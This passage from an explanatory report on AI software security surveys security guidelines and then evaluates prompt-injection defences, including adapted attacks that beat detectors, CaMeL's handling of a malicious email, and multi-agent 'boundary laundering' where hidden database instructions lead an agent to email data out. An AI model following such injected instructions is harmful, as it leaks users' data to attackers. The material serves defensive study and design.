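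Fifty-nine vulnerabilities had a dated fix that came after the first evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. This gap isn't a reliable measure of how long customers spend under attack without a fix. For 50 of the 59, the start date is when a catalogue listed the flaw, and the end date is often when a distributor such as Red Hat released its own package, which may be later than the original developer's fix.

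Comparisons between years can also mislead because recent flaws have had less time to be attacked. A vulnerability disclosed in June 2026 can't yet have a two-year gap before its first attack. If attackers use some flaws quickly and others only after years, the newest flaws will always seem to attract the fastest attacks, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. This especially affects AI software, since most of its known flaws are recent.

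The 20-hour figure for Langflow is still reliable for that flaw, because Sysdig saw the attempts itself and the advisory has a known date. It shows that a company that patches once a month can be too late. To tell whether attackers have generally become faster, researchers would need data that recorded first attacks in the same way over several years. The study's row for reports to suppliers is also empty. Tenable published the dates of its messages to Langflow, but as text in an advisory that the database could not use. Without such dates in a standard format, researchers can't calculate how long suppliers had known about a flaw when the attacks began.

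## What do security-by-design guidelines require, and what evidence do they cite?

Most AI flaws that attackers are known to have used were ordinary mistakes, such as letting anyone run code on a server. Since 2023, governments and industry groups have published guidelines meant to prevent both these mistakes and the newer problems that models bring. Most of the guidelines are voluntary, and it is often hard for outsiders to check whether a company has followed them.

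### The 2023 guidelines

Much of the later guidance builds on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with CISA and agencies from 16 other countries. It is written mainly for companies that build products on a model hosted elsewhere, like the developer of the hypothetical email assistant. Customers usually can't see enough of an AI component to judge its risks, so the agencies hold the provider responsible for its customers' security. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell customers what they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

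The advice follows a product through four stages:

- **Design:** decide whether the task needs AI at all, assess the threats, restrict the actions that the AI can trigger and make the safest settings the default.
- **Development:** check suppliers, and keep track of models, data and prompts.
- **Deployment:** control access, prepare for incidents and release the product only after security tests such as red teaming.
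- **Operation:** monitor what goes into and comes out of the system, treat major updates like new versions and share lessons with others.

Some of the advice is specific enough to have helped with later flaws. The agencies advise developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and run them in isolation. Isolation would have limited the damage from the 2026 ChromaDB flaw, which let strangers choose models whose code the server then ran.

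Other advice is much less specific. The agencies wrote it as a description of a good provider ("you apply appropriate access controls"), and the word "appropriate" is vague enough that two companies with very different controls could both say they follow the guidelines.

### The UK code, principle by principle

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turns much of this advice into numbered provisions. The code is voluntary. It uses "shall" for what a company must do to follow it and "should" for recommendations.

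Most provisions apply to one or more of three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control who may use its data and keep that data accurate. A company can belong to more than one group. For example, the email assistant's developer is also a system operator if it runs the service itself.

The code has 13 principles:

1. **Awareness:** organisations must train staff in AI security, according to their jobs, and teach developers to write secure code for AI.
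2. **Secure design:** before building a system, a company must record the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. The system must withstand attacks and have only the permissions it needs.
3. **Threats and risks:** companies must analyse threats, and do so again when they add or change a setting. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell system operators, who must tell users.
4. **Human responsibility:** systems should let people oversee them. If a company relies on human oversight as a safeguard, it must build and maintain the technical measures that make the oversight work.
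5. **Assets:** companies must keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets, protect sensitive data and plan how to recover from attacks on AI.
6. **Infrastructure:** companies must review their access controls, separate development from other work, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and test their incident plans.
7. **Supply chain:** a system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing. Companies must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
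8. **Documentation:** developers must keep records of the system's design and where public training data came from. They must also publish cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of model components that they share, so that recipients can check the files.
9. **Testing:** developers must test everything they release, and system operators must test before deployment. Both should use independent testers.
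10. **Users:** system operators must explain how they use and store people's data, and how the system can fail.
11. **Updates:** developers must provide security updates where possible and plan for cases where they can't. They should retest the system after a major update.
12. **Monitoring:** system operators must log system and user actions, and should analyse the logs for signs of an attack.
13. **Disposal:** companies must securely delete data and configuration details when they retire a system, and securely dispose of models and training data when they transfer them.

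The government describes the AI code as an addendum to its Software Code of Practice, which covers software in general. A company that read only the AI code would therefore find little about path traversal or passing text to `eval`.

### From national code to European standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the code's provisions as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a revised version, EN 304 223, as a European standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and nearly all of the code's wording. The changes are mostly practical, such as giving each provision a formal number and naming a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms.

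National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline did not apply to companies, which have to follow the standard only if a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks risks instead of setting requirements. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the first three entries are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. The other seven are:

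- supply chain risks
- poisoning of data or models
- unbounded consumption, where use of the application gets out of control and exhausts its resources or budget
- misinformation
- exposure of hidden context, such as a system prompt
- weaknesses in the databases that retrieve text for the model
- improper output handling, where code uses the model's output without checking it.

The email assistant's calculator flaw is a case of improper output handling, which is outside the top three risks on OWASP's list. But running code written by the model accounted for almost half of the model-related vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues examined. These results don't conflict, because OWASP ranks risks, while Ma and colleagues counted recorded flaws in open-source software. Still, a developer who dealt only with OWASP's top risks could miss a common and fixable mistake.

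OWASP also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and the LLM list maps its risks to the agentic ones. The email assistant's developer would need both lists because the product contains a language model and acts through tools. OWASP (2026) also announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The donation is meant to extend OWASP's advice towards controls that operate while an agent is running.

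### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, both still in draft. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is voluntary and describes outcomes that organisations should aim for. The draft received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

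The second project, a set of overlays, is closer to a checklist. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. To write the overlays, NIST matches known attacks on AI with controls, identifies which controls organisations should already have, and adapts controls to each use of AI. An overlay can still include a control that organisations should already have, such as least privilege, and add advice on applying it to AI.

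NIST (2026) planned an introduction and four overlays in a January outline. The first two drafts were due by the end of June, and the whole series was to be finished in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, lists only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline, which covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will break down. So the email assistant's developer doesn't yet have a NIST overlay for generative AI or agents.

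NIST recently replaced "AI" with "SI" in the names of both projects. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not change the documents it had already issued.

The table compares the documents that set out specific measures. The UK code and the ETSI standard share a column because their provisions are almost identical.

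| Subject | NCSC guidelines, 2023 | UK government code and ETSI standard, 2025 | NIST outline for predictive AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Providers of AI systems | Mainly developers, system operators and data custodians | Organisations that use predictive AI and already have standard controls |
| Threat modelling | Assess AI threats and document decisions | Shall analyse threats; should cover AI-specific attacks | Includes threat modelling by developers |
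| Least privilege | Limit access and the actions AI can trigger | Shall grant only the permissions needed, and assess their risk | Minimum access for users, services, models and pipelines |
| Supply chain | Check suppliers; scan and isolate outside models | Shall assess outside components; shall justify poorly documented ones | Proposes checks on components' origin and authenticity |
| Testing | Security evaluation before release | Shall test before release; should use independent testers | Proposes penetration testing |
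| Logging | Log inputs, such as prompts | Shall log system and user actions; should analyse logs | Proposes event logging and review |
| Disclosure | Give researchers consent to look for and report flaws | Shall publish a disclosure policy | No disclosure policy among the proposed controls |
| End of life | Plan for decommissioning | Shall delete data and configuration details securely | No disposal control among those proposed |

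### Which provisions can anyone check?

Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 72 separate provisions in the April 2025 specification, and the current standard also has 72. Of these, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four use both. The provisions on data disposal and supply chain security are all requirements, while most of those on human oversight and monitoring are recommendations.

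But "shall" doesn't make a provision testable. Anyone can check a company's website for a disclosure policy, and an assessor can ask to see an incident plan and the records of its last test. The requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much harder to check because it doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. In Anthropic's July coding tests of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An assessor could pass or fail the model depending on which figure they used.

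ETSI can't mean that no attack should succeed, because it acknowledges in another provision that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with controls. The testing requirement is similarly vague. A company must test its product "as part of a security assessment process", which could mean one run of a free scanner or thousands of attempts by experts.

Some provisions are easy to check but require little. The access control provision requires companies to evaluate their arrangements and identify suitable measures, but it doesn't explicitly require them to introduce those measures. The disclosure policy doesn't have to cover AI flaws, so a company could refuse all reports of prompt injection and still comply.

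A few important measures are only recommendations. One is retesting after a major update, even though test results often don't carry over from one version of a model to the next. The requirement to rerun evaluations covers developers who choose a different model, but it less clearly covers those whose supplier updates the model they already use.

### What the email assistant's developer would have to produce

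Suppose the developer runs the email assistant as a hosted service and gets its model from another company. To meet the requirements of the ETSI standard, it would need at least:

- a written explanation of the problem the assistant solves and the security risks it creates
- a threat analysis, which should cover malicious emails
- a risk assessment of each permission, showing that the assistant needs it
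- an inventory of its assets, with security checks on the model's supplier and any outside framework
- a record of the system's design, its prompts and its maintenance plans
- results of security tests, including fresh evaluations of the supplier's model
- a public disclosure policy, an incident plan and a recovery plan
- logs of what users and the assistant do
- a guide for users that explains how the assistant handles their data and how it can fail
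- a procedure for deleting data when the service closes.

The permission assessment could do the most to limit prompt injection, but its strength depends on what the developer decides to sell. If most customers only want summaries and searches, the developer would struggle to justify letting the assistant send files to strangers. But if the developer advertises an assistant that can email anyone, the product needs that permission and the standard allows it.

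The developer would also have to warn its customers about prompt injection, a threat it can't resolve because no known method stops such attacks completely. The warning should describe the possible damage and what customers can do. A company that learned that a stranger's email might make the assistant send out its files could then switch that feature off.

The older NCSC guidelines recommend more logging. They advise providers to record the system's inputs as well, including prompts, which could help an investigator find an injected instruction. Those records would also contain customers' private emails, so the NCSC tells providers to treat logs as sensitive data and follow privacy law.

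### Which duties are binding?

The EU's AI Act makes some security measures compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 15, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their providers must guard against poisoned data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality.

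These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside Article 15, though one that ranked job applications might not.

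Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. If an email assistant uses such a model, these duties fall on the model's provider and not normally on the assistant's developer.

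Model providers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which kinds of attackers their protections should stop, including outside criminals and their own staff, and to introducing suitable measures. These commitments mainly protect the model from theft and tampering, and even a model fully protected against both could still follow malicious instructions in an email.

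ETSI explains how the roles in its standard relate to those in the Act. For example, a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator can be a "deployer". But ETSI doesn't claim that a company meets its duties under the Act by following the standard. If customers install the email assistant as an app, its developer may also have to report exploited vulnerabilities under the separate Cyber Resilience Act.

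### What evidence do the guidelines offer?

The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed its plan, and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. This support is useful for a voluntary code because companies are unlikely to follow rules they consider unreasonable. But the figures only measure agreement among people who chose to respond, so they don't measure whether companies that follow the code suffer fewer attacks.

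The code also lists sources at the start of most principles. Nearly all are other guidelines and frameworks, from bodies such as OWASP, MITRE and the NCSC. The principle on updates cites only guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, and the principles on informing users and disposing of data cite no sources.

The main documents also share much of their content. The UK code builds on the NCSC guidelines, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the ETSI standard builds on both. A recommendation shared by all three is therefore little more evidence for a measure than a recommendation from one.

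The NCSC guidelines cite some technical research. Their notes refer to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on stealing models through their public interfaces, and to a working exploit that hid code in a model file. These show that the attacks are possible, but testing whether a recommended control stops them requires attacking systems with and without the control.

OWASP comes closest to using data on real attacks. Steve Wilson, who founded its LLM list, said the 2026 edition tested experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said expert judgement and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency.

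They agreed less on prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first although the data contain few cases. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security supplier's summary, OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", meaning that defences are preventing incidents. This could be right, but attackers may also prefer easier methods or go unnoticed, so the ranking still depends largely on expert judgement.

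### Evidence of adoption and results

OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of the new list in its first 48 hours. This shows interest, but not whether anyone changed a product. The NCSC guidelines, the UK code and the ETSI standard include no figures on how many companies follow them, and no comparison of attacks on companies that follow them with attacks on companies that don't.

Piao and colleagues provide a baseline for one requirement. They found no disclosure policy or security contact at 36% of the AI companies they checked. Their data end in August 2025, only seven months after the UK code came out, and many of the companies may have had no reason to follow it. Repeating the survey would show whether more companies now have policies, although other laws or customers' demands might explain any increase.

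Measuring how the guidelines affect attacks would be harder. Researchers could record which of ETSI's 72 provisions each company met and count its security incidents, but companies with skilled security teams would probably meet more provisions and also have fewer incidents for other reasons. Better logging could skew the results the other way. Companies that keep good records discover attacks that others miss, so the most careful companies might appear the least secure.

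A fairer test would run the same attacks against similar applications and change one measure at a time. This could work for restricted permissions or safer defaults, but would be much less suitable for staff training or incident plans, whose benefits may appear only during a real attack.

### Should guidelines wait for results?

There is a good case for publishing guidelines before such data exist. Nobody can measure the effect of a practice until enough companies have adopted it, and developers are already making design decisions that will be hard to reverse. Some measures can be justified without statistics. For example, an assistant can't be tricked into using an email tool it doesn't have, and a company will miss some vulnerability reports if it provides no contact address. Many of the recommendations come from long experience with conventional software, which still makes up most of an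 AI application.

This argument is strongest for cheap measures whose mechanism is clear. It is weaker for a requirement such as withstanding attacks, because it is hard to know which defences achieve it. It also doesn't help a small company decide which of 72 provisions to meet first. The UK code lets system operators consider cost when they choose controls, but nobody has estimated the benefits, so operators can't weigh one against the other.

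The guidelines ask for few measurements, and the need to publish early also doesn't explain why. The ETSI standard could have required companies to record attack success rates before and after each change, along with the number of attempts, in a common format. This would have added little to the work of testing, and researchers could later have used the records to learn which provisions made a difference.

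## Do the recommended designs stop prompt injection?

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that it is dangerous to assume, as many security specialists do, that prompt injection works like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately.

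Language models don't separate commands from data, so David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the risk and the possible damage, and to reconsider using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

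His argument concerns current models, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. For now, developers can try to make an application recognise or resist attacks, or they can limit what the model can do once deceived, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

### Filters and training

A developer can make an attack less likely to work by marking untrusted text so that it stands out, repeating the user's request after that text, or training the model on examples of attacks. The developer can also add a detector, usually a small separate model that inspects text and blocks anything suspicious.

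Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences of these and similar kinds. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but against fixed attacks or automated ones that nobody had adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned an attack for each defence. One program, for example, kept rewriting the most promising attacks. These are the results for eight of the defences:

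| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

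Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The remaining four defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks, did no better than these. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In a subset of the tests, the participants collectively beat every scenario, while the rewriting program beat 69%.

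These rates show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but they don't predict how often criminals will succeed. The researchers used plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, gave the attacking program the detector's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The 12 defences did not include CaMeL, which limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL.

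In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) called the study a valuable test of the worst case but objected that people had often helped to create the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce. They built an automated attacker that learns only whether each attempt worked and gets six rounds to improve. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, while the automated attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. The earlier study reached 71% with a stronger attacker and a different setup, but the lower rate still shows that PIGuard's perfect score against the standard attack was misleading.

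With PIGuard and the Protect AI detector, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the detectors removed harmless text that the agents needed. The detectors worked worst when users delegated the most. With PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, but in 54.2% where the user had asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list", because an attacker's entry in the list doesn't have to look like an attack.

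Newer models resist the standard attacks much better, even without added defences. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tests per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the limits of the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, people successfully attacked all 13 models at least once.

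### Permissions and approvals

A developer who expects some attacks to succeed can start with least privilege, giving the application only the permissions it needs. David C recommends a strict version that came out of an online discussion. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the user's files, so an email assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it reads a stranger's email. This would protect the files even if the model followed the attacker's instructions, but it would also prevent the assistant from attaching the right brochure in reply to a new customer's request.

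OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. One solution is to make the agent ask a person before doing anything risky. But people who see many such requests may start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. This is a single case that didn't involve an agent, but Hunt knew far more about such attacks than most users do.

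Users might pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose three levels of approval. The agent could list calendar events without asking, would need a quick confirmation to move a file if untrusted data was involved, and would need much stronger approval to send an email. The wording probably matters too. "Send payroll.xlsx to an address you have never used?" gives the user a better chance of noticing an attack than "Allow email tool?"

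### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these ideas into a simple test. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The hypothetical email assistant has all three. Its developer could let it read email only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't handle enquiries from new customers. The developer could remove its access to private data, but then it couldn't search the user's files. Or the developer could require a person to check any email to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it, but then it couldn't answer strangers on its own.

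The third property is easy to misjudge because an assistant with no email tool may still be able to communicate with the outside world. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could leak data through the web address of an image. One of Meta's hypothetical examples, a travel assistant, guards against this by refusing to open web addresses it has put together itself.

Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection. It doesn't keep false information out of the agent's reply, and it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta reports no tests of how well the rule works.

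### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions. Each one gives up some of what an unrestricted agent could do:

| Pattern | How it works | What it rules out | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Summarising what an action returns | Very little through outside content |
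| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Choosing a new action because of something it reads | Change the content of an email already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Passing free text from the documents to the model that acts | Make the model misclassify the attacker's document |
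| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Planning that depends on what the text says | Change a detail that the second model extracts, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted text | Any step that the program doesn't include | Change data that the program passes to a tool |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the request's exact wording | Influence an earlier step, such as a database search |

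Most of these patterns rule out requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the agent would have to take new instructions from the list. The researchers accept this loss because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current models. They recommend that developers build agents for narrower jobs. For an email and calendar assistant, they suggest the plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern.

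### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of code then execute. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. If the email assistant used CaMeL, it would go through five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

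```
mail = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email with a label that records where it came from.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools and can return only an email address, but hidden text might persuade it to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
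4. The interpreter gives the address the same untrusted label as the email, because the address came from it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. The attacker's address isn't one of the user's trusted contacts, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

The dual LLM pattern alone would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, prevent this. Step 5 uses ordinary code to check where the address came from, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

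The protection still depends on the rules and on the user. If the hidden text makes the quarantined model return the address of another trusted contact, the reminder goes to the wrong person. If the address is unknown and the user approves it without looking, the attacker receives the email. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden.

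### CaMeL's results and costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, though their reference for this figure leads to a different paper. Ma, Li and colleagues provide a more informative comparison because they tested ten defences in the same way. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. ROPE, a newer system that, like CaMeL, traces where data came from, reduced ordinary task completion by at most seven percentage points in the main tests. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison had designed ROPE.

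CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, partly because its privileged model has to write its program before any tool has returned a result. An ordinary agent can work out a result's format by looking at it, but the privileged model needs the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool's description. Even then, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed in a benchmark of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink further as models improve.

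CaMeL also has less measurable benefit for stronger models. No attack in the team's security tests succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so CaMeL couldn't improve its score. A company that uses such a model would give up some usefulness for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls and estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, but they base this on the speed of GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to current models. A smaller quarantined model could reduce the overhead, and Willison notes that it might run on the user's own computer, which would keep private emails from the company that hosts the privileged model.

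A simplified copy of CaMeL may not work as well as the original. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control that fixed permissions from the user's request alone, as CaMeL does, but lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. It hardly changed attack success rates. The researchers caution that this result doesn't apply to every version of CaMeL. Of the three defences in this part of their tests, only Meta SecAlign measurably improved security, although Nasr and colleagues had beaten it 96% of the time with adapted attacks.

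### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many products now use an orchestrator, an agent that gives parts of a task to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

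The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handled the hidden instruction as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put the summary containing that instruction into its message to a third agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction and added an email to its program. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

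They also prove that if users can make any reasonable request, some request will cause one agent to read untrusted text and include it in its instructions to another. Protecting each agent separately therefore can't secure the whole system unless the agents have no source of untrusted data.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The orchestrator can tell the notification agent to "send the provided content to Julie", but it has to pass the summary as a labelled value that the agent's privileged model can't read. Parameterised database queries work in a similar way. In the multi-agent tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the average completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent.

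The researchers ran these tests without rules about recipients or private data, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. The tests therefore measure only whether an attacker can add steps to an agent's plan. If a company also added the check in step 5 of the Bob example, its agent might complete fewer tasks.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trusted.

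When an agent combines data, the label on the result keeps the restrictions from every source. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a report, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a note, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either source is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

FIDES can then apply two rules before a tool runs. An action with consequences must come from trusted data, and everyone who receives information must have permission to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a prompt injection, but it would stop the attacker from sending a secret to someone who shouldn't have it.

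A simple version of this system would soon be useless, because the agent could take no important action after reading one untrusted email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner, as CaMeL does, and lets a quarantined model answer narrow questions about it. If the question is whether an email mentions an invoice, the answer can only be yes or no. An attacker might change the answer but couldn't use it to pass on an address or a new instruction, so a developer may decide these answers are safe enough to act on.

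FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules. Hiding the text was not enough by itself, because practical attacks still worked without those rules. With rules in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old. AgentDojo's standard attacks are also weaker than the adapted ones that got past the detectors, although rewording an attack doesn't change the label on the text.

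### What the guarantees cover

Designers often say these systems provide guarantees. CaMeL guarantees what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can call tools only as its program allows and untrusted data can't add new steps. But untrusted data can still affect which of the existing steps the agent takes. If the program pays an invoice when an email confirms delivery, a false confirmation triggers the payment without breaking the guarantee.

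Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to a place where an attacker could read it. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could work out from the agent's behaviour. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times, so anyone who can see the website's logs learns the number. Preventing all such leaks would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

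The proof also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A user might paste text from a malicious website into a request, and the planner would treat it as the user's own words. Tool descriptions may come from whoever runs an MCP server, so a developer who connects an unknown server can't assume they are trustworthy. Wrong labels or badly written rules would also undermine the protection, even though the proof would still be correct.

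These guarantees don't ensure that the model's text is true. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to say that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the user asks for a summary of new email. The quarantined model could include the false account number in the summary, and the assistant would show it to the user without calling a forbidden tool or revealing a secret. The user might then send a payment to that account. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the assistant's output for suspicious content before the user sees it, but the scanner would be another detector that attackers could learn to get past.

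## Do safer defaults and file formats reduce ordinary flaws in AI software?

Designs like CaMeL limit what an attacker can do through a model, but they don't correct ordinary mistakes in the surrounding software. Developers can look for those mistakes one at a time, but they can also change a programming language, file format or default setting to make a whole class of them impossible or much rarer. The best evidence for the second approach comes from Android.

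### Android's move to memory-safe languages

A program written in C or C++ can accidentally read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't. An attacker who controls what it writes there can often take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these mistakes through automatic checks. Around 2019, Android's developers began shifting new code to these languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place.

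The table combines figures from Google (2022) and Google (2024):

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |

The number rose slightly in 2023 before falling again. In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

The total number of flaws fell much less at first. In 2022 Google reported about 20 a month over the previous four years. If the counts and shares in the table cover the same flaws, other kinds of flaw rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. Google argues that Android still became safer because memory-safety flaws are usually the most dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of all flaws but 86% of the critical ones. Over several years they accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that attackers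 were known to have used. Google's posts don't give the number of attacks each year, so they are evidence of fewer dangerous flaws but only indirect evidence of fewer attacks.

### Why the old code could stay

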